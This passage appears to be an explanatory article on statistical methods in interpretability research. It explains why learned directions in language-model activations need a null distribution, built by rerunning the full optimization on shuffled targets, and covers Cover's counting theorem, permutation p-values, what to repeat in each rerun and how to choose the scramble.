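# Rerunning the full optimization on shuffled targets to build a null distribution for learned directions

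## Learned directions and the problem of a search that always finds something

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning in which researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal numbers. They often look for directions, which are combinations of those numbers that track some property of the input or that change the network's behavior when altered. Researchers usually find a direction by optimization, adjusting it on a set of examples until it predicts a label or produces a wanted output. An optimizer strong enough to find a real direction is often strong enough to produce one that looks impressive even when no real direction exists.

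One way to check a learned direction is to shuffle the optimizer's targets, rerun the full optimization, and repeat both steps many times to see whether the real result stands out from the shuffled ones. This is a form of permutation test. It takes much more work than trying a few random directions, which is what many papers do instead.

### Activations and directions

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes on a given input are its activations. Researchers most often study those in the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum through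 a linear map. The list for each token has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones; 4,096 is common in mid-sized models.

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point h in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is another list w of the same length, and the position of h along it is a weighted sum of coordinates:

w·h = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + … + w_4096 h_4096

A single coordinate is the special case of a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest 0. There is little reason to consider only single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers search over all directions, which expands the set of candidates from 4,096 coordinates to a continuum.

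A learned direction is a vector chosen by fitting or optimization rather than fixed in advance. A learned subspace is the same thing with several dimensions. The target is whatever the fit has to match, such as class labels or a desired behavior. The search is best defined as everything the data could influence before the result went into the paper, including the fitting, the choice of layer and token position, the tuning, the restarts and the decision to stop.

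### Probes, steering vectors and interchanges

A linear probe is a classifier that takes activations as its input. Researchers run the model on labeled prompts, save h for each, and fit w and b in

P(label = 1) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An even simpler recipe subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other and uses the difference as w. The model itself never changes, so a probe shows that information is available at some site and leaves open whether the model does anything with it.

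A steering vector is an intervention. Researchers add it to the state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

with α setting the strength. One common way to get v is to take pairs of prompts, one showing the behavior and one not, and average the differences between their activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of the method's unreliability to those differences failing to point the same way. Other researchers optimize v by gradient descent on the model's output.

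An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, runs the model on a base input while replacing part of its state with the value from a second, source input. To replace only the part that lies in a subspace, write the state on the base input as h_b, the state on the source input as h_s, and collect perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace as the columns of a matrix P. The patched state is

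h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The projection PPᵀ keeps only the part of the difference between the two states that lies in the subspace, and the rest of the base state does not change.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the formula with a toy network that computes "x_1 and x_2" for inputs of 0 or 1. The network's two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs true if the units sum to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), which sums to 0.60, so the output is false. The source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If the network stores x_1 somewhere, copying only x_1 from the source should change the output to true. Copying the first hidden unit fails, since 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54. Copying along the direction p = (0.94, 0.34) works.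 The base state lies at 0 along p and the source state at 1, so the patched state is the base state plus p, or (0.60, 1.28). This sums to 1.88, so the output is true, which shows that the network stores x_1 spread over both units.

With two hidden units, a person can find that direction by hand. For real networks, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). A researcher writes a hypothesized causal model, a small program with named intermediate variables, and works out what it would output if one variable took its value from the source input. DAS freezes the network's weights and uses gradient descent to find a subspace where swapping in activations from the source input makes the network produce that counterfactual output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the patched network's output matches the causal model's counterfactual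 output. An IIA of 100 percent on all inputs means the causal model fully accounts for the network's behavior under these swaps.

Unlike a probe's optimizer, the DAS optimizer has access to the network's output, which matters a lot for false positives. It adjusts the subspace until the output is correct, but the objective doesn't require that the network normally use that subspace.

### What a search does to a p-value

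Suppose someone flips a coin ten times and gets nine heads. The null hypothesis is the default explanation being tested, in this case that the coin is fair. The test statistic is a number computed from the data, such as the count of heads. The null distribution describes how often the statistic takes each value when the null hypothesis is true. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten fair flips, one has ten heads, ten have nine, 45 have eight, and so on. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For nine heads it is 11/1,024, or about 0.011, which is low enough that most people would start to doubt the coin is fair.

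Now suppose the same person flipped a hundred coins ten times each and reported the best one. If all hundred are fair, the chance that at least one shows nine or more heads is 1 − (1,013/1,024)^100, about 66 percent. The chance of at least one perfect ten is about 9 percent. The reported count is accurate, but the statistic is now the highest count among a hundred coins, and its null distribution is concentrated at much higher counts than the one for a single coin.

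Someone who did not know the formula could still get the right answer by flipping a hundred fair coins, recording the highest count, and repeating this a few thousand times. Repeating it with only one coin would give a precise estimate of the distribution of a single coin's count, but the comparison requires the distribution of the highest count among a hundred.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a famous case of this error. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the standard analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the same error in a BERT language model with random, untrained weights. Across 300 movie-review sentences, some of the model's activation components correlate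 with review sentiment at p < 0.05.

The standard correction for running a list of tests is to require stronger evidence in proportion to the number of tests, and according to the paper, this should remove its own example. A gradient search over a continuum of directions has no list of tests to count, but a related question is how many different labelings a direction could fit.

### Cover's count

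The answer dates from Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*. Take N points in d dimensions and label each one plus or minus, which gives 2^N possible labelings. A labeling is linearly separable if some direction w makes w·h positive for all the plus points and negative for all the minus points. If the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number of separable labelings is

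C(N, d) = 2 × [ binom(N−1, 0) + binom(N−1, 1) + … + binom(N−1, d−1) ]

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The labels do not appear in the formula, and neither does the arrangement of the points.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the sum above by adding one point at a time. If some plane that separates a labeling of the existing points can pass exactly through the new point, nudging the plane puts the new point on either side, so the old labeling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise, a separable labeling gives rise to one. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so C(N, d−1) labelings are of the first sort, and C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1). Applying this repeatedly gives the sum. In a plane, 6 of the 8 labelings of three points are separable, as are 8 of the 16 labelings of four points.

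With 1,000 prompts and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, N is smaller than d, so the sum covers the entire row of binomial coefficients and equals 2^999. Doubling it gives 2^1000, which is the number of possible labelings, so every labeling is separable. Algebra gives the same result. Requiring w·h = +1 on some prompts and −1 on the others gives 1,000 independent equations in 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution whatever the signs are, with 3,096 dimensions of freedom left over. A researcher could therefore label each prompt by coin flip and still find a direction that classifies all of them perfectly.

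So in this setting, perfect accuracy on the fitting data is not evidence for the claim. Rerunning the search on shuffled labels would show this, because every rerun would also score 100 percent, but it would not support the claim. To tell a real label from a scrambled one, a researcher needs a statistic that does not saturate, such as accuracy on prompts held out of the search.

More data helps, but less than one might hope. Half of all labelings are separable when N is twice d, which here means 8,192 prompts. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) restates Cover's limit result that, as the dimension grows, a random labeling is almost surely separable below that ratio and almost surely not above it. At 10,000 prompts, the chance of perfectly separating coin-flip labels is below one in 10^70. But an imperfect fit can still look good. An ordinary least-squares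 fit of 10,000 coin-flip labels on 4,096 well-spread coordinates explains about 41 percent of their variance (4,096/10,000) and classifies roughly 80 percent of its own training examples correctly, an accuracy that would be taken as a finding in many contexts.

Activations can violate the assumption of general position. Two prompts that end in the same token have identical embeddings at that token before any layer has acted (assuming the embedding carries no position information), so no direction can give them different labels. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026), Häberle and Bölcskei argue that the assumption usually fails for data concentrated on low-dimensional structures, and prove that the number of separable labelings is then at most C(N, r), where r is the number of dimensions the points span. If the activations of 1,000 prompts spanned only 300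 dimensions, fewer than one labeling in 10^30 would be separable. Real activations are messier, with most of their variance in relatively few dimensions and a little in nearly all of them. How much a given search can extract from them is hard to predict from theory, but running the search on scrambled labels is an easy way to find out.

### The typical direction and the best one

Cover's theorem concerns the best direction for a given labeling, not a random one. On 1,000 prompts with coin-flip labels, the fitted direction classifies every prompt correctly, while a random direction is right about 50 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. The cosine between them has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The closest of a million random directions has a cosine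 of around 0.08, while gradient descent can get most of the way to 1.

Statisticians found the same contrast in projection pursuit, the search for "interesting" low-dimensional views of high-dimensional data. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) builds on a theorem of Diaconis and Freedman. Roughly, if the data vectors are numerous, similar in length and nearly perpendicular to one another, most one-dimensional projections look like a bell curve however much structure the data contain, so a random projection can miss that structure.

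The best projection can show structure that is not there. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, study points drawn from pure Gaussian noise. When the points vastly outnumber the dimensions, every direction gives a bell curve. When the two numbers are comparable, as is usual in interpretability, some directions give projections that are clearly not bell curves, and an algorithm can find them. Huang and colleagues work out exactly which shapes a broad class of gradient-type algorithms can reach. They also note that some shapes may exist along some direction but be computationally hard to find.

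A null distribution for a learned direction should show what the researcher's own optimizer, with the same learning rate, restarts and stopping rule, finds when the target is meaningless. The best possible direction is too strict a standard if the optimizer could never have found it, and a random direction is too lenient. No general theorem predicts this result for DAS on a language model, so the search has to be rerun on shuffled targets.

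### Random baselines in practice

Many steering papers compare their learned direction with a random one. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a score of 65.87 on MGSM, a set of math problems in several languages, with vectors computed for each language. Random vectors rescaled to the same length score 62.43. This comparison controls for length, which matters because adding any sufficiently long vector will disturb a model. It doesn't show how much of the 3.4-point gap would remain if the researchers had computed their vectors the same way from examples with the languages mixed up.

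*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that steering Gemma-2B-IT along optimized directions produces a structured pattern of losses, while steering along random directions produces a nearly flat one. The paper concludes that only semantically meaningful directions can produce such structure. This doesn't follow, because the two sets of directions differ both in meaning and in whether they were optimized, and either difference could explain the pattern. Steering along directions optimized toward a meaningless target would separate the two explanations.

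Random directions can also affect a model's output. In a steering experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the outcome labeled SOCIAL by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The probe-guided direction had a larger effect, by 18 to 34 points depending on sign and strength. The paper cautions that one random direction does not characterize arbitrary directions. Drawing a few hundred would fix that and give a good estimate of what *unsearched* directions do.

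*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) benchmarks methods for finding causally effective directions. Its score is a log odds-ratio, which is zero when an intervention has no effect on the model's choice between two continuations. On a model with a billion parameters, DAS averages 10.74 and a random vector averages 0.03. But DAS also does well when the researchers replace the correct continuations with arbitrary words, so the comparison with a random vector is not conclusive by itself.

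A random-direction baseline tests whether a result is better than an unsearched direction, while a rerun, meaning one repetition of the whole search on shuffled targets, tests whether it is better than the same search with meaningless targets. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran both comparisons on the same effect and got conflicting results. The experiment gave language models multiple-choice questions with a cue naming a wrong option, then asked them to explain their answers. A direction fitted to recover the cue from the activations did so with an R² of up to 0.95, and intervening along it shifted the explanation.

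Eftekharizadeh's first control was a random direction drawn to match the covariance of the activations, a much better baseline than uniform noise because it favors the directions in which activations vary. The cue direction outperformed it in all three random seeds, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The second control was a direction fitted with the same pipeline on scrambled cue labels. It reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, with edits of comparable size. Most of the model's apparent use of the cue therefore came from the fitting procedure, which the random-direction control had not revealed.

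Interpretability researchers usually fit the directions they study. When they don't, as with a single coordinate chosen before the experiment, a random direction is a good comparison, and rerunning the optimization on shuffled targets would add nothing.

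## The test, step by step

The rerun test takes only a few lines of code once the search is fully automated, but usually it isn't, because a person made some of the choices.

### The algorithm

1. Write the search as a program that takes prompts and targets as input and returns a learned direction. Any choice that depended on the targets has to happen inside the program.
2. Pick a test statistic T that is larger the better the direction works. Accuracy on held-out prompts would do, or the size of the shift that a steering vector causes.
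3. Run the program on the real targets to get T_0.
4. Scramble the targets, for example by shuffling the labels among the prompts.
5. Run the whole program again on the scrambled targets, with a fresh random seed, and record its statistic.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are B reruns, with statistics T_1 to T_B.
7. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of reruns with T_b ≥ T_0) / (1 + B)

The values T_1 to T_B make up the shuffled-target null. If 3 of 199 reruns match or beat the real result, p is 4/200, or 0.02. If none does, p is 1/200, the smallest value possible with 199 reruns.

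Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran this test on a direction for truth in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The data were 45 pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". At each of 29 layers, the pipeline took the main direction of the differences between paired activations and scored it on held-out pairs by AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one (0.5 is chance). The test statistic was the highest AUC across layers, 0.938. Each rerun randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs and repeated the whole pipeline, including the scan over layers. The 200 reruns averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. None reached 0.938, so p was 1/201.

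The null mean is well above 0.5 even though the labels were noise. A researcher who assumed chance was 0.5 would have credited the direction with some of the performance that comes from the layer scan alone.

### Why the formula works

Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the labels have nothing to do with the activations. The observed assignment of labels to prompts is then one possible shuffle among many, and no more probable than the others. This is exchangeability: under the null hypothesis, the permuted data sets are as probable as the observed one. (Whether it holds depends on the scramble. Shuffling freely across all prompts can violate it when the prompts come in groups.)

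The program treats all B + 1 data sets in the same way, so their statistics are exchangeable too. T_0 is therefore equally likely to land at any rank among them. It is the largest with probability 1/(B + 1) and among the k largest with probability k/(B + 1). With 199 reruns, p is at most 0.05 only if T_0 is among the ten largest of 200 values, and the probability of that is 10/200, or exactly 5 percent. In general,

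P(p ≤ α) ≤ ⌊α(B + 1)⌋ / (B + 1) ≤ α

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ties count against the real result, so they can only make the test stricter.

The reruns all rearrange the same data, so they are not independent draws from a null distribution. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, point out that earlier proofs overlooked this, and that a valid proof needs the allowed shuffles to form a group. This means that leaving the data unchanged counts as a shuffle, every shuffle can be undone by another allowed shuffle, and two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single allowed one. It then makes no difference which of the B + 1 data sets came first, because shuffling any of them would have produced the same kind of collection. "Balanced" permutations relabel exactly half of each class so that the shuffled labels are uncorrelated with the real ones. They do not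 form a group, because they leave out the real labeling, and they produce too many false positives.

The proof does not depend on how the search works or what T measures. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) states more generally that any summary statistic can be turned into a valid p-value this way. Even accuracy on the training data is allowed. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, explain that a classifier that overfits the real labels also overfits the shuffled ones, so the null distribution already includes the overfitting.

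As an example, Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov tested whether the characteristics of 1,003 defendants in drug cases predicted which of nine judges' calendars a court had assigned them to, supposedly at random. They used a regression with 206 coefficients. The textbook significance test rejected a true null hypothesis about 35 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. For one calendar, it gave a p-value of 0.007, while the permutation test, which refitted the regression on every shuffle, gave 0.241.

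### Why the ones are there

It is tempting to drop the ones and report the fraction of reruns that beat the real result. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, show that this rejects true null hypotheses too often. If b of m reruns match or beat the real result, the fraction b/m is an unbiased estimate of the ideal p-value, but an unbiased estimate will sometimes fall below the threshold when the ideal p-value is above it. Under the null hypothesis, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m, so the chance that b/m falls at or below α is

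(⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1)

With 20 reruns and a threshold of 0.05, this is 2/21, or 9.5 percent. With 100 reruns it is 5.9 percent, and the excess over 5 percent hardly matters for a single test.

The error is much worse with many tests, because the fraction can be exactly zero and no correction for multiple tests can raise a zero. Phipson and Smyth describe a genetics study with 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero and remain significant after any correction. The same would happen to an interpretability researcher who tested 30,000 candidate features.

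The ones in the formula count the real result as one of the B + 1 arrangements. When the shuffles are drawn with replacement, the formula gives a slightly larger p-value than it should, because the same shuffle can come up twice. With two groups of five and 100 random permutations, a real result that no shuffle matches has an exact p-value of 0.0080 rather than 0.0099. With 50 prompts in each class, there are about 10^29 distinct labelings, and the difference is negligible.

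### What belongs inside the loop

Each rerun has to repeat any choice that the real targets could have influenced. This usually includes the choice of layer and token position, because researchers tend to report the site where the direction worked best. Each rerun then has to scan the same layers and positions and keep its own best. If the researcher tried five learning rates on the real targets and kept the best one, each rerun also tries all five and keeps its best. Similarly, if the reported direction is the best of ten random restarts, each rerun uses ten restarts and keeps the best result for the null distribution.

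Early stopping is easier to get wrong. Each rerun should apply the same stopping rule as the real run, rather than reuse its step count. If training on the real targets stopped at step 3,000 because validation accuracy peaked there, a rerun should stop wherever its own validation accuracy peaks, measured against shuffled targets.

Even choosing the sign of a direction can inflate its accuracy. Flipping a probe that gets 45 percent of its test prompts right produces one that gets 55 percent right. With 100 test prompts and meaningless labels, always choosing the sign that scores better on those same prompts gives an average accuracy of about 54 percent. In Vicidomini's pipeline, the sign is one of the few things that depend on the labels. Swapping the labels in a pair reverses the difference between its activations but doesn't change the main axis of the set of differences. The reruns therefore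 had the same 29 candidate axes as the real run, and only the sign, the choice of layer and the scoring changed.

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) measures how leaving model selection out of the shuffled reruns affects false positives. It simulates data with no real effect, picks the best of K candidate models, and computes the null distribution both by refitting only the winner on shuffled labels and by repeating the selection on each shuffle. The two methods agree when there is only one candidate. Refitting only the winner rejects the true null hypothesis 10 percent of the time with four candidates and 24 percent with eight, while repeating the selection keeps the rate at 3 to 4 percent. Eight candidates is a small search by interpretability standards, since 32 layers, three token positions and five learning rates already make 480.

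Medical researchers with similar problems have rerun long pipelines on each shuffled dataset. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) kept the brain-scan features and cross-validation folds fixed, shuffled the outcomes across patients 200 times, and repeated all the tuning each time. *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, on a blood test for sepsis, reselected its 300 candidate genes in each of 1,000 permutations. Keeping the original genes would have leaked the original selection into the null distribution.

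Some choices are hard to automate. A researcher who dropped a few odd prompts, or switched data sets after disappointing results, can't repeat that judgment 200 times. The researcher can instead replace the judgment with a rule, such as using the data set with the highest validation score, or make the choice on data that the test does not reuse.

Anything fixed before the researcher saw the targets doesn't need to be repeated for each shuffle. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data, tests a single number chosen in advance, so it needs no correction across layers. It still refits the probe on every permutation. For probes, the activations can be computed once and reused, since they don't depend on the labels.

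A rerun can also be weaker than the real search for a technical reason. Eftekharizadeh fitted the cue direction from contrasts between answer options, which requires a chain of contrasts connecting the options. If shuffling had broken those chains, the directions from the reruns would have been poor for a reason unrelated to the cue. In a check of 200 shuffles per fold, the shuffled contrasts were always connected, while the real ones sometimes split into as many as three groups. A similar check is worthwhile whenever shuffling might leave the optimizer with less usable data.

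### The precedent from chemistry

Drug chemists had this problem decades before interpretability researchers did. They build equations that predict a compound's biological activity from descriptors, which are numbers such as molecular weight or charge. A typical study has a few dozen compounds and hundreds of descriptors, so some combination nearly always fits the data.

Their check is called y-randomization or y-scrambling, where y is the response. *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (Rücker, Rücker and Meringer, 2007) defines it as comparing the original model with models built for shuffled responses, using the original pool of descriptors and the original model-building procedure. Both conditions matter because if a chemist keeps the selected descriptors and only refits their coefficients, the null distribution doesn't account for the selection.

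Kubinyi (2004), in *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models*, measured how much the significance threshold drops when the model search is not repeated on scrambled data. The dataset had 31 compounds and 53 descriptors, which allow 317,682 different models with up to four descriptors. The best model used three descriptors and had an F value (a measure of explained relative to unexplained variation) of 23.27. When Kubinyi scrambled the activities and refitted only those three descriptors, 1 percent of the fits had an F value above 9.9. Searching all 317,682 models again on each of 1,000 scrambles raised that 1 percent threshold to 16.0. The real model exceeded both thresholds, but a model with an F value of 13 would have passed only the incorrect, lower one.

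Rücker and colleagues also compared scrambling the responses with replacing the descriptors by random numbers. The random numbers gave a higher average best fit. Real descriptors are correlated with one another, so a pool of 53 offers fewer distinct chances to fit noise than 53 independent columns would. Activations are correlated too, so a search on Gaussian noise is a poor substitute for a search on real activations with shuffled labels.

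The method is still routine in the field. *Molecular modeling design of antitrypanosomal pyrazolone derivatives targeting Chagas disease* scrambled its activity values 50 times, and models fit to the scrambled values still explained an average of 25 percent of the variance in their training data.

### The best of 32 layers

For example, a researcher might fit a probe at each of 32 layers, score each on 100 test prompts split evenly between two classes, and report the best layer. If the labels are meaningless, each probe's accuracy has a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. We assume for now that the layers are independent.

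The highest of 32 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer averages about 60 percent on meaningless labels. The 95th percentile of the best layer's score is the value that all 32 layers stay below with probability 0.95. Each layer must therefore stay below it with probability 0.95^(1/32), or 0.9984, which puts the value 2.95 standard deviations above the mean, near 65 percent.

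If the researcher's best layer scores 62 percent, the p-value for that layer alone is about 0.01, but the chance that at least one of 32 independent layers does as well is about 29 percent. A null built from single-layer scores would therefore make a fairly ordinary result look significant.

In a real model, the layers' scores are correlated because each layer adds to the residual stream it received. A probe that happens to do well at layer 14 therefore tends to do well at layer 15. This lowers both figures. If all 32 layers always gave identical scores, the best layer's score would have a mean of 50 percent and a 95th percentile of about 58 percent. Real models fall between that case and full independence, and the reruns show where they fall without anyone having to model the correlations.

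*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether language models answered medical questions correctly, then retrained them on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label probes had a mean AUC of 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer's AUC averaged about 0.56, ranging from 0.497 to 0.622 across four models and four writing styles. A best-layer score on real labels should therefore be compared with the best-layer scores on shuffled labels, not with 0.488. The finding still holds up, since the probes trained on real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77.

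Each rerun has to use the same shuffle at every layer to capture the correlation between layers. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows why in a study of where binding-site information first appears in a 48-block protein-structure model. A common rule places the onset at the first of three consecutive layers where a probe beats its null threshold. On synthetic data with strongly correlated layers and a weak signal that started at stage 20, this rule placed the onset at stage 1. On the real model with shuffled labels, it found an onset in 12 to 17 percent of reruns. Requiring five consecutive layers reduced this to 4 to 7 percent, close to the intended 5 percent.

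With a separate shuffle at each layer, the null scores of neighboring layers would be independent, runs of three would hardly ever occur by chance, and the bad rule would have looked safe. When the statistic is a maximum over layers, separate shuffles cause the opposite error. The independent scores produce a higher null, so the researcher may miss a real effect.

### Choosing the statistic

The p-value is valid whatever statistic is used, but some statistics make it useless. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) contains an example. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had Qwen3-1.7B answer introspective questions and practical ones, such as how to change a tire. They looked for features that were more active in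 the introspective answers that used philosophical vocabulary.

To rank the features, they divided each difference in average activation by the standard deviation of the differences across all 32,000 or so features. This standardized score came out larger under random labels than under the real ones, because the standard deviation also changes with the labels. Suppose that with real labels the largest difference is 30 and the standard deviation is 1, because many features differ between philosophy and tire-changing. The standardized score is 30. With random labels, the largest difference might be only 1.5, but if the standard deviation drops to 0.03, the score is 50.

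Dividing every difference in a run by the same number doesn't affect how the features rank within that run, but it ruins comparisons between runs. A permutation test on the standardized score would not have rejected a true null hypothesis too often, but it would have missed a very large effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the raw difference instead. With the real labels, the largest difference was 31.55. Across 200 permutations, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never came close to 31.55.

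A maximum over layers can have a milder form of the same problem. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its permutation null was wide at layers whose activations vary along only a few dimensions and much narrower at layers where the variation is more even. With a maximum over raw scores, most of the null maxima will come from the layers with wide nulls, and a clear effect at a layer with a narrow null may not stand out. One fix is to convert every score, including those from the real run, to its rank among all B + 1 runs at the same layer, and then take each run's best rank across layers.

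It is best to choose a statistic before looking at the null distribution. If someone tries accuracy, AUC and log-odds and reports whichever gives the smallest p-value, that selection becomes part of the search, and each rerun on shuffled targets would have to repeat that selection.

### Three summaries of one null

The p-value measures how rarely the search does this well on scrambled targets. A second summary is the excess over the null mean, which is T_0 minus the average of the reruns, in the units of the statistic. A third is the share of the effect that the null reproduces:

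share = (null mean − c) / (T_0 − c)

where c is the value for no effect at all, such as 0.5 for an AUC or 0 for a shift in behavior.

The p-value and the share of the effect that scrambled targets reproduce can give very different impressions of the same result. Suppose a steering vector shifts a model's answers by 10 points, and 200 vectors fitted to scrambled targets shift them by 7 points on average, with so little spread that none reaches 10. The p-value is 1/201, the lowest possible with 200 vectors, yet the scrambled targets reproduce 70 percent of the effect. Eftekharizadeh's cue directions were in roughly this position, since scrambled labels reproduced most of their effect.

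The p-value is also a poor guide to the size of an effect because it reaches its minimum easily. Vicidomini tested the truth direction on three data sets. The AUC was 0.938 on well-known facts, 0.792 on more obscure ones and 0.638 on a mixture of sources, but the p-value was 0.005 each time. In *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López (2017) ran 2,331 experiments with standard classifiers and rated each p-value and F-score (a common measure of classification quality) as good, neutral or poor. The two ratings differed in about half the experiments, including 182 where the p-value was good and the F-score was poor.

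Another chemistry case shows how all three summaries can matter. In *SCRAMBLE'N'GAMBLE*, Lipiński and Szurmak (2017) fitted models using up to three of 89 descriptors to the binding strength of 21 steroids. The ten best explained 76 to 81 percent of the variance, which many chemists would accept. The best models from 300 scrambled searches averaged 54 percent, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Assuming a bell curve, they put the null's 99th percentile at 83 percent, which none of the ten real models reached. On steroids outside the training set, the ten models explained 2 to 32 percent of the variance.

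| Study | Real result | Null mean | p-value | Excess | Share reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicidomini, AUC on well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.588 | 0.005 | 0.350 | 20% |
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, largest activation difference | 31.55 | 1.43 | 0.005 | 30.12 | 5% |
| Lipiński and Szurmak, variance explained by the best model | 0.811 | 0.544 | about 0.015 | 0.267 | 67% |

The p-value in the last row uses the same bell-curve assumption. The best steroid model would have passed at the usual threshold of 0.05, and only the share was a strong hint of the later failure.

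A low p-value and a good fit together don't guarantee useful predictions. Kubinyi's winning model easily beat the scrambled searches. But when Kubinyi repeated the full search on random sets of 21 compounds, only 1.6 percent of the winning models reached an r² of 0.6 in predicting the other 10.

The excess and the share describe the search, and they don't divide a result into real and noise parts. Picking the best of 29 layers inflates the score most when all the layers are equally useless, as they are in the reruns. When one layer is clearly the best, the search would pick it under almost any sample, so selection adds little to its score. Vicidomini's 20 percent therefore means that a search over meaningless labels gets a fifth of the way from chance to 0.938, not that a fifth of the truth direction's performance is an artifact.

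## Choosing what to scramble

Each way of scrambling the targets tests a different null hypothesis. Scrambling removes some connection in the data, and the reruns show what the search finds without it, so a low p-value is evidence for that connection. If the scramble breaks several connections at once, the p-value doesn't show which of them the learned direction depends on.

### Eight prompts

Suppose a researcher wants a direction that encodes which continent a city is in, and has four cities and two templates.

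| City (X) | "X is on the continent of" | "Which continent is X in? Answer:" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | Europe | Europe |
| Rome | Europe | Europe |
| Tokyo | Asia | Asia |
| Delhi | Asia | Asia |

Each of the eight cells stands for one prompt and shows its class. A real study would need far more prompts, but with eight we can count every scramble.

### Row-level shuffles

A row-level shuffle reassigns the labels prompt by prompt. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight prompts European and the other four Asian. Swapping the two class names normally doesn't change a probe's score, so there are only 35 distinct splits, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03.

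Zeng and Wang (2026) studied how language models track a hidden rule in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. They grouped activations into eight conditions and scored the same 35 splits, which are all the ways to divide the conditions four against four. Four of the splits were named for what they separate, such as which rule was in force, and the plots show these alongside the unnamed ones.

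Some unnamed splits closely resemble a named one. Of the 70 labelings in the city example, 36 agree with the real labels on exactly half the prompts, but 16 agree on six of the eight. The p-value formula is valid only if labelings that resemble the real one are kept, for the same reason that it rules out balanced permutations.

A row-level shuffle breaks every link between prompts and labels, including any link through the continent, the city or the template. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore supports only the weak conclusion that the labels are related to something in the activations.

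### Shuffles within a template or topic

Suppose the researcher had carelessly used the first template for three European prompts and one Asian prompt, and the second for one European and three Asian. A direction that depends only on the template would then classify six of the eight correctly. With 80 prompts in the same proportions, fewer than 2 in 100,000 row-level shuffles would produce an imbalance this large between the templates. The test would correctly reject the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations, even though the direction would have nothing to do with continents.

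Shuffling the labels separately within each template fixes this. Every rerun has the same imbalance as the real data, so the template direction scores 75 percent every time and gets a p-value of 1. Only a direction that carries information beyond the template can get a low p-value. The balanced table above has 6 × 6 = 36 possible within-template labelings.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) describe a similar restriction in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* for checking whether a classifier works equally well for two groups of people. They shuffle group membership separately within the positive and negative examples, so the test remains valid when one group has more positives than the other. The same approach works for shuffling within topics, source data sets or bins of prompt length.

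### Shuffles of whole groups

Paris appears in both templates. If a random split puts one Paris prompt in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe can get the test prompt right by recognizing Paris, without any general representation of continents.

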